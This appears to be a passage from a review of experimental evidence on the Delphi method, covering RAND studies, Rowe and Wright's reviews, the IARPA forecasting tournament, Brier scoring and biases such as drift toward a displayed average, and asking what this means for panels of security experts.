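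Dalkey's team ran its main series of experiments in the spring and summer of 1968. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The researchers chose facts that the students would not know but could estimate from what they did know. Between rounds, the students saw the median and the middle half of their group's answers.

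Dalkey compared the medians before and after this feedback for eleven groups and 220 questions. The median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64 per cent of the changes were improvements. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than one time in a hundred, and no group had more medians get worse than better. The practical gain was modest, though, as improvements outnumbered deteriorations by 38, or about one question in six. Dalkey found the gain in accuracy less dramatic than the convergence.

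The students might have improved simply by thinking again. To check, Dalkey had two groups answer a second time without feedback, one after 24 hours and the other after half an hour. The 24-hour test also had a control group that received feedback.

| Between the first and second rounds | Median better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, all eleven groups | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| No feedback, 24-hour test | 9 | 2 | 9 |
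| Feedback, control group in the 24-hour test | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| No feedback, half-hour test | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Reconsidering answers without feedback did not help. Dalkey wrote that the same groups definitely improved once they received feedback before a third round, but this was true only of the half-hour group, where nine medians improved and five got worse. In the 24-hour group, six improved and six got worse. With only 20 questions per group, the difference between the two groups in the 24-hour test could easily be chance. Medians tended to improve after feedback in the large sample, but only these two small tests show what happens without it.

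Dalkey also tested whether sharing written reasons helped. Students whose second answers lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers explained them, and the group read a summary before the third round. This group did no better than a control group that saw only numbers. All of this extra feedback was opinion, and Dalkey thought that hard information might work differently. In a security panel, that would mean circulating material such as an unpublished incident report as well as colleagues' arguments.

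The largest gains came in two experiments where Dalkey asked students for low, middle and high estimates instead of a single number. The estimates were chosen so that the true answer had a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of being lower. In one experiment, the median improved on ten questions and got worse on only one, the best result in the series. In the other, it improved on 14 and got worse on five, while in a control group that gave single numbers it improved on seven and got worse on one. That comparison is hard to interpret because Dalkey sent back means instead of medians, and the means happened to be closer to the truth. Still, the results give some support to protocols such as IDEA that ask experts for a range.

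In another experiment, the students learned the right answer after each question. Their individual first estimates improved with practice, and on later questions the second round no longer improved the group's median. Specialists who already get regular feedback on their judgements may therefore gain less from a second round, although the experiment's 20 questions are too few to be sure.

### Twelve studies to two

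Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, collected the experiments that compared Delphi with simple aggregation. Twelve studies favoured Delphi, two favoured simple aggregation and two were ties, which is the most widely quoted result in this literature. Rowe and Wright's later article on expert opinion breaks the total down by study.

| What the researchers reported | Studies | Counted as |
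|---|---|---|
| Significant gains in accuracy over the rounds | 5 | For Delphi |
| Delphi better more often than not, or by a margin that was not significant | 5 | For Delphi |
| Delphi better under some conditions only | 2 | For Delphi |
| No substantial difference | 2 | Tie |
| Delphi less accurate | 2 | For simple aggregation |

If each of the 14 studies that favoured one side had been equally likely to favour either, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because seven of the 12 offered only qualified support. Of the five that reported significant gains, two came from Erffmeyer and colleagues, who may have analysed the same data twice, and one was Rowe and Wright's own.

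Gustafson and colleagues (1973) produced the clearest result against Delphi. Their Delphi groups were less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight questions, and less accurate than separate groups of people working independently on six of eight. Boje and Murnighan (1982) found that Delphi panels became less accurate over the rounds on three of four questions. The two studies that found a tie were Fischer (1981) and Sniezek (1990). Rowe and Wright discount Sniezek's result because the panellists all had the same information and so had nothing to learn from one another.

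This kind of count weights every study equally, regardless of its size or the size of the difference it found. The two contrary studies asked at most eight questions each, and Boje and Murnighan had at most seven groups of each size. Some of the evidence for Delphi is just as limited. Brockhoff (1975), for example, ran only one group of each size.

The count also depends on which comparisons researchers reported. Rowe and Wright point out that any study of Delphi's accuracy could compare averages across rounds, but several do not report the comparison. If researchers were less likely to report it when nothing had changed, the count exaggerates Delphi's advantage. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999), published with the original review, adds that the few existing validation studies often do not describe the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell what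 made a panel more accurate.

Comparing a panel's first and last averages also doesn't show what caused the improvement. In the experiments by Boje and Murnighan and by Parenté and colleagues (1984), some groups answered again without feedback. Rowe and Wright conclude from these experiments that the feedback was unnecessary or even harmful, and blame its poor quality. Yet the Parenté study is one of the 12 studies counted in Delphi's favor. A panel can beat its first-round average without its members learning anything from each other, and in that case the facilitator could get the same gain by asking each expert to reconsider alone.

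### When feedback helped

In the best-known test of different kinds of feedback, Rowe and Wright's *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), the group that read other people's reasons improved more than the groups that saw only averages or no feedback.

In the same experiment, people whose first answers were more accurate changed them less afterwards, which supports Dalkey's account of holdouts and swingers. Confidence did not predict who would change, although Scheibe and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment that confident people changed less.

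None of the three groups received averages and reasons together, the combination Rowe and Wright recommend in practice. They cite Best (1974), who found some evidence that judgements were more accurate with both than with averages alone. Later evidence is more favourable to averages alone. According to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), a 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl found that either statistics or arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback.

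Sharing reasons did not help Dalkey's students, perhaps because of the kind of question they were asked. Someone guessing the number of telephones in Africa has few arguments that could help anyone else. A forecast usually rests on several steps of reasoning, and a reader may be able to spot a mistake in one of them.

Panelists' knowledge of the subject also affects how much extra rounds help. Jolson and Rossow's computing and naval panels, described earlier, improved only on questions from their own fields. Riggs (1983) had students forecast the winning margins of college football games, and the Delphi procedure improved their forecasts more for the game they knew more about.

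These results suggest that a facilitator should decide question by question whether to run a second round. A panel of malware analysts might improve its answers about malware in a second round but worsen its answers about hospital budgets, so the first-round average may be safer for questions outside the panel's field. The evidence is limited, since Jolson and Rossow asked their experts for facts they could look up, not for forecasts.

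Parenté and colleagues reported that their panels became more accurate over the rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would happen. Security officials often ask whether an event will happen, for example whether a hostile group will attempt a biological attack. If the finding holds for panels of security experts, extra rounds would help less with these questions than with questions about timing.

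### Meetings and nominal groups

Rowe and Wright judge Delphi substantially more accurate than ordinary meetings, but only somewhat more accurate than simple averages. Five of the studies they reviewed favoured Delphi over meetings, one favoured meetings and two found no difference. In a ninth, by Brockhoff, Delphi did better on almanac questions and worse on forecasts, although the forecasts may simply have been harder.

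Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, removed two of the studies that favoured Delphi because they had not measured accuracy on numerical questions. Of the remaining studies, three favoured Delphi, one favoured meetings, and the same two were tied.

The RAND experiments on meetings were small. In the experiment with ten graduate students described earlier, the questionnaire method was more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions and discussion on seven, which could be chance. In another, 23 students first answered alone, then again after seeing the median, and once more after talking in groups of two or three. Feedback improved the median on eight questions and made it worse on four. Discussion improved it on nine and made it worse on eight, so it added almost nothing.

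Dalkey also cites a doctoral study in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups free to choose their own method were more accurate on two. All the groups then met to discuss a few of the indicators. Discussion made most of the Delphi groups' forecasts worse and improved most of the other groups' forecasts. Discussion may help people who have not yet exchanged views and harm those who have. But the Delphi groups also started with better forecasts, so a change was more likely to make them worse.

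The nominal group technique, in which members hold a discussion between private estimates, has done about as well as Delphi. Of six comparisons that Rowe and Wright list, two favour the nominal group technique, one favours Delphi and three found no notable difference. In Gustafson's study, Delphi did worse than simple averages, meetings and nominal groups, and in Fischer's it tied with all three. The totals for these three comparisons are not independent evidence, because the same few experiments appear in several of them.

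In a 1979 experiment by Miner, groups whose leaders were trained to direct a discussion significantly outperformed Delphi groups. However, Miner's score multiplied the quality of the answer by how well the group accepted it, so the result does not show that the groups with trained leaders were more accurate.

Graefe and Armstrong ran the broadest direct comparison. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, most with four to six members. Eleven groups used Delphi, 11 held meetings, 11 worked as nominal groups and 11 used prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out according to the correct answer and the final price is the group's estimate. Every group answered the same ten questions about percentages. For example, one question stated that 4.1 per cent of Americans were 65 or over in 1900 and asked for the share in 2000. Delphi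 participants saw everyone's estimates, ranges and comments before answering a second time.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Compared with the mean of members' own first estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Significantly better on 3 questions, worse on none |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | Significantly better on 3, worse on 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | Significantly better on 2, worse on none |
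| Meetings | 7.21 | Not compared, as members gave no first estimates |

The differences between the four methods were small enough to be due to chance. Only Delphi significantly beat the mean of the first estimates over all ten questions, and Graefe and Armstrong call the gains modest. Some of the improvement may have come from the calculation, because the researchers used the mean for the first estimates but the median for the final Delphi answer. The nominal groups benefited from the same switch and had no significant gain overall, so the switch may not explain all of Delphi's gain.

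The students had little to exchange because they all answered the questions from similar general knowledge. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to do better when members know different things, as experts on a mixed panel would. They also expected real meetings to do worse than theirs, which had no hierarchy. Their groups were five students who had just met, whereas a security meeting might include a general and several junior analysts.

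The students liked meetings and nominal groups better than Delphi, and Delphi better than the markets. But the Delphi groups were the most confident in their results, and the people in ordinary meetings were the least confident. A sponsor who needs panellists to support the result may care about this as much as about a difference of one or two percentage points.

### The sceptics' case

Sackman's 1974 report predates most of these experiments. He examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. He objected that researchers asked vague questions, chose their experts unsystematically and accepted snap judgements on complex issues. He also cited considerable evidence that the answers of experts and laypeople were often indistinguishable.

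Sackman argued that Delphi estimates remain suspect unless researchers test them against independently verifiable outcomes. He recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be sound. He wrote that his analysis suggested, but did not prove, that most results from existing applications were unreliable.

Researchers have partly met his demand. Ten of the 12 studies that Rowe and Wright count as favouring Delphi appeared in 1974 or later. However, laboratory tests do not validate any particular study of security threats.

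Most of Sackman's objections, such as vague questions and poorly chosen experts, also apply to a single-round survey. His charge that feedback manipulates a group into agreement is more relevant to choosing between one round and two because, if he is right, a second round makes the group appear more certain without adding knowledge.

Later sceptics have asked whether Delphi makes forecasters more accurate or merely induces consensus. To study this, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, modelled when people forecasting Australian rules football changed their opinions. Others doubt that the gains are large. Graefe and Armstrong report that a 1991 review by Woudenberg found only a slight advantage for Delphi, even over unstructured meetings.

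### Are laboratory panels real Delphi panels?

Rowe and Wright reply that many experimenters tested a poor imitation of Delphi. The typical experiment used students instead of experts, asked trivia instead of questions the panellists cared about, and gave panellists only averages as feedback, without the reasons behind the ratings.

The results on knowledge and on reasons support them to some extent. Panels did better on subjects they knew, and in the 1996 experiment reasons led to better revisions than averages did. But reasons did not help the students in Dalkey's experiments.

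Supporters who dismiss Gustafson's result because laboratory panels are unrealistic cannot consistently cite the 12 favourable studies as proof that Delphi works, since most of those studies used the same simplified procedures. Rowe and Wright avoid this inconsistency by treating the experiments as different versions of a loosely defined technique.

A few experiments came closer to real working conditions. In Sniezek's *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), existing work groups made four sales forecasts in real time, using Delphi and three other group techniques. Rowe and Wright place it among the studies where Delphi beat simple averages either more often than not or by a margin that was not significant.

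In a later review, *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe shifted their focus from whether Delphi works to when people are right to change their minds. They concluded that a change of opinion after a group exchange is most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and minority opinions have some protection. Many experimental groups lacked this variety because they consisted entirely of students from one university.

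### Experiments published since 2020

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that comparing Delphi groups of five and nine people would take 60 groups of each size, or 840 people, to have a reasonable chance of detecting a moderate difference. They used this to explain why the older experiments, which had only a handful of groups, settled so little. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so ties and contrary results are hard to interpret. It can also produce a large gain by luck.

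The researchers simulated the rest of the panel. They first collected yes-or-no forecasts and reasons from 30 people, then asked 252 others to forecast the same ten news events, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. Each of the 252 then read between 6 and 18 of the stored answers, with twice as many against their view as for it, and could revise their own.

Unexpectedly, people changed their minds less often in groups of ten than in groups of seven, then more often again in larger groups. Group size did not affect how much their answers improved. As in the 1996 experiment, confidence in the first answer did not predict who would change, so a facilitator cannot assume that unsure panellists will change their answers and confident ones will not.

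The design did not test Delphi against a simple average, because every participant faced pressure from an opposing majority, whether their own answer was right or wrong. In a real panel, the majority is sometimes right, and whether a second round helps depends largely on how often it is.

In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues studied how people coped with the reading, using what appears to be the same experiment, with the same numbers of participants. They found no evidence that groups of up to 19 overloaded or discouraged anyone. Participants rated the workload at a median of 53 out of 100, about the same as playing a video game. The amount of reading is therefore a weak objection to circulating everyone's reasons in panels of this size, at least when the questions are short. Experts who write several paragraphs on each threat would give one another much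 more to read.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports a laboratory experiment on methods similar to Delphi. Participants answered multiple-choice questions several times and saw only a summary of the group's answers between attempts. They influenced one another substantially, even though they were anonymous and even on purely logical questions. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to be confidently wrong.

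Hackers sometimes plant clues to mislead intelligence analysts into blaming another country. If most of a Delphi panel believes the clues, feedback will show the few doubters a confident but wrong majority. The first-round average would also be wrong, but it would include the doubters' original answers. A Delphi study can keep those answers too if the facilitator publishes the first-round results along with the final ones.

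No security agency could recruit the hundreds of specialists that Bolger's calculation requires. Comparing a panel's first-round average with its final average takes far fewer people, because the panel serves as its own control. The facilitator only needs to keep the first-round answers and ask about outcomes that will eventually be known.

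## Do extra rounds improve forecasts of real political and military events?

Individual forecasters usually predicted political and military events better after exchanging views with others. The evidence is less clear that the group's average, which a sponsor would use, also improved. Most of the evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to forecast hundreds of events, such as whether the Turkish government would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. Most questions had an answer within a year. They were much closer to an analyst's daily work than almanac questions are, and nobody could look up the answers.

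### The Brier score

The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. If p is the forecast probability of an event, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

Brier score = (p − x)² + [(1 − p) − (1 − x)]² = 2(p − x)²

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.5. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who calls an event 90 per cent likely. The forecaster scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if the event happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it does not.

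Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Lower scores are better, and an analyst who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so, but 0.60 by claiming to be certain. A single score is weak evidence of skill, so researchers average scores over many questions. These averages also depend on how hard the questions were, so it is risky to compare people who answered different questions.

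A group's score can differ from the scores of its members. Suppose two analysts put the chance of a border clash at 40 and 80 per cent, and then each moves toward the other. If the clash happens, they score as follows:

| | Forecasts | Average of the two analysts' scores | Score of their average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 40% and 80% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| After feedback | 55% and 65% | 0.325 | 0.32 |

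The analysts' own scores improve by 0.075 on average whether or not the clash happens, but their average forecast is still 60 per cent, so the group's score does not change. As with the earlier ransomware estimates, convergence alone makes individuals more accurate on average without making the group more accurate.

### What changed between rounds in the IDEA groups

Researchers at the University of Melbourne, who were part of one of the five teams, tested the IDEA protocol, in which participants discuss a question between two private estimates. *The Intelligence Game* (Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues, 2012) describes the first year, when four Australian and three American groups of six to ten people answered three to five questions a month. Participants needed only an interest in world affairs to join. For each event, they gave their highest and lowest probabilities and then a best guess,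 and between rounds they discussed the answers by email under their own names.

Among people who revised their forecasts, second-round forecasts were 23 per cent more accurate than first-round ones. Wintle and colleagues concluded that discussion improves group averages. But the figure excludes people who kept their first answer, and some of the gain may come from forecasts converging.

They also compared the groups with the tournament's baseline, the plain average of forecasts from a separate pool of analysts. The American groups beat it by 10 per cent and the Australian groups by 51 per cent, slightly more than the 47 per cent achieved by a prediction market that the same team ran. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the Australians may have done better because their groups were more diverse. However, the Australians answered a different set of questions, which were chosen to resemble the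 American ones but may have been easier. The baseline also came from different people, so even a fair comparison would not show how much the second round improved the forecasts.

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues pooled the data from all four years in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. The data cover 150 people, in groups of about ten, who each answered at least one of 155 questions. Most of those who changed their answers moved toward what actually happened. Among people who answered at least four questions, about three quarters had a better average Brier score in the second round.

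The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, and Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that repetition alone might explain the gains. Time is another possible cause, because real events get easier to forecast as the deadline approaches and news comes in. In a different team's experiment, untrained people who worked alone and saw nobody else's forecasts improved from an average score of 0.44 in a question's first week to 0.40 in its middle two weeks and 0.31 in its last. The IDEA groups had less time between rounds, so this effect was probably smaller for them, but their second answers still benefited from newer information.

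There is less evidence on group averages, but it points the same way. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found that discussion made the tournament forecasts only modestly less independent, and that improvements in the group's accuracy made up for this loss. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that the protocol did well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market. Some of their results were not statistically significant, and they warn that the study may have been too small to detect important effects.

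### Discussion, confidence and weighting

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues found that participants' accuracy, measured by average Brier score, correlated strongly with how many comments they wrote and how many articles or other resources they shared or opened. This may mean that discussion helps, but conscientious people probably both read more articles and make better forecasts, with or without discussion.

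Participants also became more confident after the discussion, giving narrower ranges around their best guesses. But the people with narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated. Confidence was also not clearly related to how active people had been, so the researchers suspect that it rose because participants saw other people's ranges, not because they learned anything in the discussion. If so, a panel that sees only numbers may become more certain without learning anything. A sponsor should not treat narrower ranges in the last round as evidence of better forecasts.

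Giving more weight to people with good records improved the results slightly. From the third year, the researchers put the previous year's best performers in a separate group without telling them. This group was more accurate than the others each year, though not significantly. In 2013–14 the researchers had enough data to weight its members by their performance, which improved accuracy slightly more, but again not significantly. The test also favoured weighting, because the researchers appear to have calculated the weights from the same forecasts they used to evaluate them.

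Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, looked for signs of skill that do not require a track record. They compared many weighting rules on the tournament data and on forecasts of whether scientific findings would replicate. Most rules were more accurate than the plain mean and median, but most performed very similarly to one another.

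One of these rules requires two rounds because it gives more weight to people who changed their answers most. The researchers hoped willingness to change one's mind would be a sign of skill. In Dalkey's RAND experiments, however, the students who kept their answers had been more accurate to begin with, which suggests the opposite. Both could be true, because people who change their minds may improve a lot and still be less accurate than those who were right from the start.

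### Teams and people working alone

The Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. According to *ACE Forecasting*, a US government case study, it beat the benchmark forecasts by more than 70 per cent, against a target of 50 per cent. That result reflects everything the project did, including training forecasters, selecting talented ones and combining their forecasts statistically. Mellers and colleagues ran randomised experiments inside the tournament to measure the effect of working together.

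In the first year, they assigned 1,593 people to one of three conditions. Some forecast alone. Others worked alone but saw the distribution of the crowd's forecasts, much as in a Delphi study with numerical feedback. A third group worked in online teams of up to 25 people, who could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise one another's reasoning. Everyone could update their forecasts until a question closed. The table gives the average Brier scores (lower is better) of people who received no training in probability.

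| First-year condition | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, but shown the crowd's forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Seeing the crowd's forecasts helped untrained people only a little. It helped more among people who had taken a 45-minute course in probability. Their last-week scores were 0.29 alone, 0.23 with the crowd's forecasts and 0.19 in a team. Across all the training conditions, team members were significantly more accurate than people who saw the crowd's forecasts, who were in turn significantly more accurate than people working alone. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how early people first answered and how often they updated. Teams were also more accurate in the second year, when the researchers compared them only with people working alone.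 Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* puts the advantage over working alone at about 10 per cent.

The gap between teams and people who only saw numbers supports Rowe and Wright's view that reasons are more useful than averages. Mellers and colleagues credit the sharing of articles and arguments, and team members who commented more were somewhat more accurate (correlations with Brier scores of −0.19 and −0.22). But team members also received extra instruction in how to judge evidence, explain forecasts and criticise constructively. That instruction, or the motivation of having teammates, may explain some of their advantage.

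Mellers and colleagues say their results strongly contradict theorists who favour independent forecasts. Their published comparison does not quite test that view, because it uses individual scores, while the argument for independence is about the accuracy of the average forecast. Testing it would require averaging equal numbers of forecasts from solo forecasters and from team members, then comparing the accuracy of the two averages. The team members' average might still be more accurate, since they had more information, but by less than their individual scores suggest.

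In the second year, the project put its 60 best forecasters into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. In the last week of a question, they scored 0.07, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams. They also updated more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Nobody tested equally talented people working alone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of talent from the effect of putting talented people together.

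The superforecasters' continued success shows that some people are consistently better at forecasting. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found the same in more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. The better forecasters tended to have higher cognitive ability and more political knowledge, and to be more open-minded. Wintle and colleagues found no link between accuracy and age, experience or thinking style in their first year, but they studied far fewer people. An agency that expects to consult the same specialists repeatedly could therefore benefit from scoring them on short-term questions and inviting the most accurate ones back.

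### Building probability models together

Intelligence analysts often need to work out what several pieces of evidence imply together, which takes more than a single probability. BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is an online system that guides a group through this task. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes the system as a structured technique for building Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Software uses these networks to calculate how new evidence should change a conclusion.

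For example, an analyst might put the chance that an insider leaked a document at 20 per cent. The access log then shows that someone opened the file late at night. The analyst would expect this in 80 per cent of cases with an insider and in 10 per cent of cases without one. The probability of an insider rises to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

People who try this in their heads may answer 80 per cent because they forget how unlikely an insider was at the start. With several pieces of evidence, some of them related, the calculation becomes too hard to do by intuition.

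In BARD, each person first builds a causal network alone, then sees other group members' networks and can revise their own. The developers tested this step by having people with a little training draw networks for two problems, look at six other people's networks for each, and revise their own if they wished. The revised networks were better on average than the originals. Exchange may be more useful here than in a panel that estimates one number, because a facilitator can average probabilities but not networks that disagree about what causes what.

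The main test of the whole BARD system compared 25 groups of six to nine people using BARD with 58 people working alone with ordinary office software. Over five weeks, both worked on three reasoning problems written to tempt people into common fallacies. On each problem, the BARD groups scored 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher, a very large difference.

The developers tested BARD as a complete package of training, modelling software, report templates and group work, and they note that the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They did not compare the groups with an average of independent answers. The problems had correct answers that the researchers could calculate, so the test measured reasoning from given evidence. An analyst forecasting a coup also has to decide which evidence matters and how far to trust it.

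### Specialists and forecasters on catastrophic risks

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 specialists, many of them experts on nuclear, biological or AI risks, and 89 superforecasters about disasters that might not happen for decades, if ever. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another.

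The specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts hardly moved. At the end, the median specialist gave about a 20 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster gave about 9 per cent. The relative gap was wider for a catastrophe caused by AI, at roughly 12 per cent against 2, and narrower for nuclear war, at roughly 8 per cent against 4.

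These participants had more time and more access to one another's reasons than almost any Delphi panel, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The two sides may also have started from different assumptions that no shared fact could settle, such as how much past predictions of doom should count against new ones.

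As with Boddie's panel on biological attacks, the average depends mainly on who takes part, so inviting more specialists or more superforecasters would move it toward that group's view.

The tournament also included short-term questions, partly to see whether specialists or superforecasters had better judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the questions whose answers were known by 2025 and found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the two groups. Both had underestimated progress in AI. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The specialists were closer, but this is only weak evidence that they are right about extinction.

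### How far the results carry over to rare attacks

The IARPA tournament shows that discussion can help people forecast events a few months away. Several of the conditions that made this possible are missing when a panel estimates the chance of a nuclear or biological attack over several decades.

Tournament forecasters had a steady supply of news to share, and the advantage of working in a team grew as the news arrived. Team members scored 5 to 17 per cent better than people working alone in the first week of a question and 17 to 38 per cent better in the last week, depending on the year and their training. A panel asked about the next thirty years always has little fresh evidence to discuss, like a tournament team in the first week of a question.

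Forecasters also saw their own scores regularly, so they could learn when to trust their judgement. Even so, they were often too confident. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that early forecasts made with complete certainty were correct only about 70 per cent of the time. Specialists in kinds of attack that have almost never happened get no such feedback.

The Brier score would be of little use in judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 1 per cent, and a panel says 0.1 per cent. Its expected score is 0.01996, less than 1 per cent worse than the 0.01980 expected for a panel that gives the right answer (lower is better). A logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more severely, would be about 25 per cent worse for the mistaken panel. But with either score, researchers would need a large number of comparable forecasts to tell the two panels apart,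 since both consider an attack very unlikely.

Averages over many ordinary events can hide poor performance on a surprise. In one tournament, forecasters estimated the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, roughly the share of four-month periods with such a clash, and reasonably lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. The confrontation came on 11 December, when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death.

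The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. Those scores are equivalent to steady forecasts of about 15 and 19 per cent. One event is not enough to conclude that teams are worse at anticipating surprises, and a low forecast may have been right even though the event occurred. But an agency that worries mainly about rare disasters would need to know how teams perform on many such questions, which the tournament's overall scores don't show.

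Hanea, Burgman and colleagues also say they do not know whether discussion would work as well among people who compete for status or guard their information. This doubt applies to short-term security forecasts too. The volunteers in the tournament had little reason to hide a useful article from their teammates, but analysts from rival agencies may have to withhold a report that would change their colleagues' minds.

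## Which biases does Delphi reduce, and which remain?

Anonymity helps reduce deference to rank, domination by talkative people and fear of losing face in committee meetings. A single anonymous questionnaire does the same, so the choice between a Delphi study and a simple average depends on whether feedback and a second answer reduce any other bias, and whether they add new ones.

The table compares the two methods when they start with the same experts and the same questions.

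| Bias | One anonymous survey | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to rank, domination, fear of losing face | Little or none | Little, unless the panellists meet |
| Drift toward the displayed average | None | Added by feedback |
| Anchoring and framing by the questions | Present | Present |
| Wishful answers | Present | Present, but smaller in later rounds |
| Overconfidence | Present | Present, and sometimes greater after feedback |
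| Loss of dissenters between rounds | None, though people can decline to answer | Possible |
| Panel chosen from one network | Present | Present |
| Different panels, different answers | Present | Present |

### Rank, talk and losing face

*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) reports that Van Gigch and Hommes saw status and tone of voice influence meetings in California's prison service, where six to eight counsellors and psychologists met to agree on sentencing recommendations for the courts. The researchers reported that a Delphi procedure eliminated both influences. They still recommended a modified meeting for this work because the participants had fixed opinions that further rounds could not improve.

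Studies of anonymity itself are less encouraging. OBrien counted 19 studies from 1936 to 1974 that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones. Thirteen found no difference in the answers, and most of the other six found differences of little practical importance. But these studies are a weak test of deference to rank, because a junior analyst may answer a researcher's signed form frankly and still hesitate to contradict a general who will see the answer.

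The experiment by Gustafson and colleagues produced the clearest result against Delphi, but its panellists were not fully anonymous because they received their written feedback in one another's presence. OBrien therefore considers the result inconclusive.

Sackman objected that the meetings in early comparisons were unusually bad. In the doctoral study of economic forecasts that Dalkey cited, the discussion groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator. In Dalkey's own experiment, the researchers picked the leaders at random. A competent chair can restrain a talkative colleague, so Delphi's advantage is probably smaller over a well-run meeting than over these.

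There is even less evidence on whether Delphi reduces the fear of losing face. Rowe and Wright plausibly argue that a private second answer lets people change their minds without embarrassment, but testing this would require a comparison group that revised in public.

Facilitators can also bring back the biases that Delphi is meant to reduce. Some give more weight to panellists who say they are confident. Encel, Marstrand and Page, whom OBrien quotes, warned that self-ratings of confidence reflect personality as well as the quality of the answers, so confident people regain the influence they have in a committee. Written reasons may reveal their author, especially in a small field where specialists know one another's views. The facilitator can paraphrase the reasons, but then has more control over what the panel reads.

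### Drift toward the displayed average

When panellists move toward the group's real median, an observer cannot tell whether they learned anything from it, so some researchers have shown panels a false median instead. OBrien cites three such studies, and in all of them the average answer moved toward the false median.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer ran one of these experiments and described it in Linstone and Turoff's book. In class, 21 people rated the importance of nine goals for an imaginary transport project on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the researchers replaced the ratings for the goal of keeping costs down with a much lower set. They chose it because the group had largely agreed on its rating. In the second round, the ratings for this goal shifted by the equivalent of 38 per cent of the class, more than for any other goal, and some people moved toward the false mean.

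In the third round, the class saw its real second-round ratings and mostly returned to its original view. The mean for the goal was 5.86 in the fourth round, still slightly below the 6.14 of the first. Later rounds with honest feedback can apparently undo most of the effect of one misleading summary, but a two-round study ends before that can happen.

The class was rating values, so nobody could be right or wrong. *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique* (Tolon, 2005) used questions with correct answers. Participants with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes, which they knew enough to do reasonably well. Most still moved toward a false group answer. Repeating the procedure strengthened the effect, and most participants became more confident in their answers. Tolon concluded that being qualified in a subject is not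 enough to make someone a good Delphi panellist.

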